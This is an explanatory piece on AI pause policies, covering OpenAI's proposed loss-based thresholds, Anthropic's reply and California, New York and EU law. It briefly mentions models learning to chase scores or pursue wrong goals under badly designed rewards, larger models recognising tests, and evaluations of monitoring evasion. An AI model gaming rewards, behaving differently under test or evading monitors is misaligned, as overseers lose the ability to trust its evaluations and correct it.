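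OpenAI now requires safety cases for research with agents. Work stays stopped until someone has argued that it is safe, whereas usually someone has to detect a danger before work stops. The rule is only as good as the judgment of the people who approve the cases, but it protects against some dangers that no test has revealed.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had also stopped general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. The pause is evidence that a company may stop even without a binding promise. But it applies to general release, so it protects the public from misuse and does much less about theft or the risks from models used inside the company.

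Voluntary pauses are also hard to predict. A company that chose to pause can resume whenever it wants, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it resumed because the safeguards were finished or because the competition had become too strong. A good if-then commitment states in advance what has to be true before work resumes.

Critics outside the companies want more than this. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, criticised Anthropic in November for racing towards AI that can build itself. Around the same time, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

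### A limit for every developer

OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds, based mainly on perplexity, would remove much of the disadvantage of stopping alone. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. Developers would agree not to cross each threshold until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

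Pachocki reports that loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on OpenAI's internal code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models developed their strongest abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He uses a general measure mainly because a developer cannot write a dangerous-capability evaluation for an ability it has not imagined.

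In its proposal of 30 November, OpenAI also called for evolving limits on how far AI exceeds human intelligence. Shared thresholds of this kind amount to an if-then commitment that includes a pause and has the same trigger for everyone. They would still need agreement on the numbers and somebody to enforce them.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied within two weeks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw serious drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The main problem is that loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, which can make the model far more capable without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his figures for OpenAI's models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that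 combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Pachocki had acknowledged this weakness himself.

Kaplan also expects developers to manipulate the measure once it becomes a limit. A limit on loss alone could push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. In Anthropic's automated tests, misalignment scores fell from 3.19 for its small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the larger Fable 5.2. This suggests holding back pretraining might not make models safer, but the larger models may also be better at recognising tests.

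He would combine several cues: benchmarks taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. He also proposes a delay before a developer uses a new frontier model to build its successor. The delay would cover a period that a pause on public release does not, when the model already has access to important systems inside the company.

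Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a METR researcher who doubts that it is exactly right for setting limits but prefers it to computing power, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. This is also a reason not to base safety margins on raw computing power, though effective compute does account for better algorithms.

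The two companies disagree more about which cue to use than about whether to pause. A combination of measures would be harder to manipulate and would miss less, but a single number is easier to write into an agreement and to check. A sensible compromise would be to use loss as an early warning, since a developer can forecast it before training ends, and to base the decision to stop on tests of the finished model.

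### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union all require developers of the most capable models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. None of their rules appears to automatically require developers to stop development when safeguards are late.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the framework they publish and allows fines if they do not. A promise to pause could therefore become enforceable if a company put it in that framework, but that also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, and the company meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature originally passed it, would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the act much closer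 to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

The European rules come closest to requiring a pause. Companies that sign the code of practice under the AI Act agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, but they set the criteria themselves. The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That power covers the European market, so it could keep a model from users there without stopping its training elsewhere.

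California also defines a frontier model by computing power, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in training. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, many of them far less. A company that has trained one model above the threshold is still subject to the law, but duties that apply only to individual frontier models might not cover most of the models it releases.
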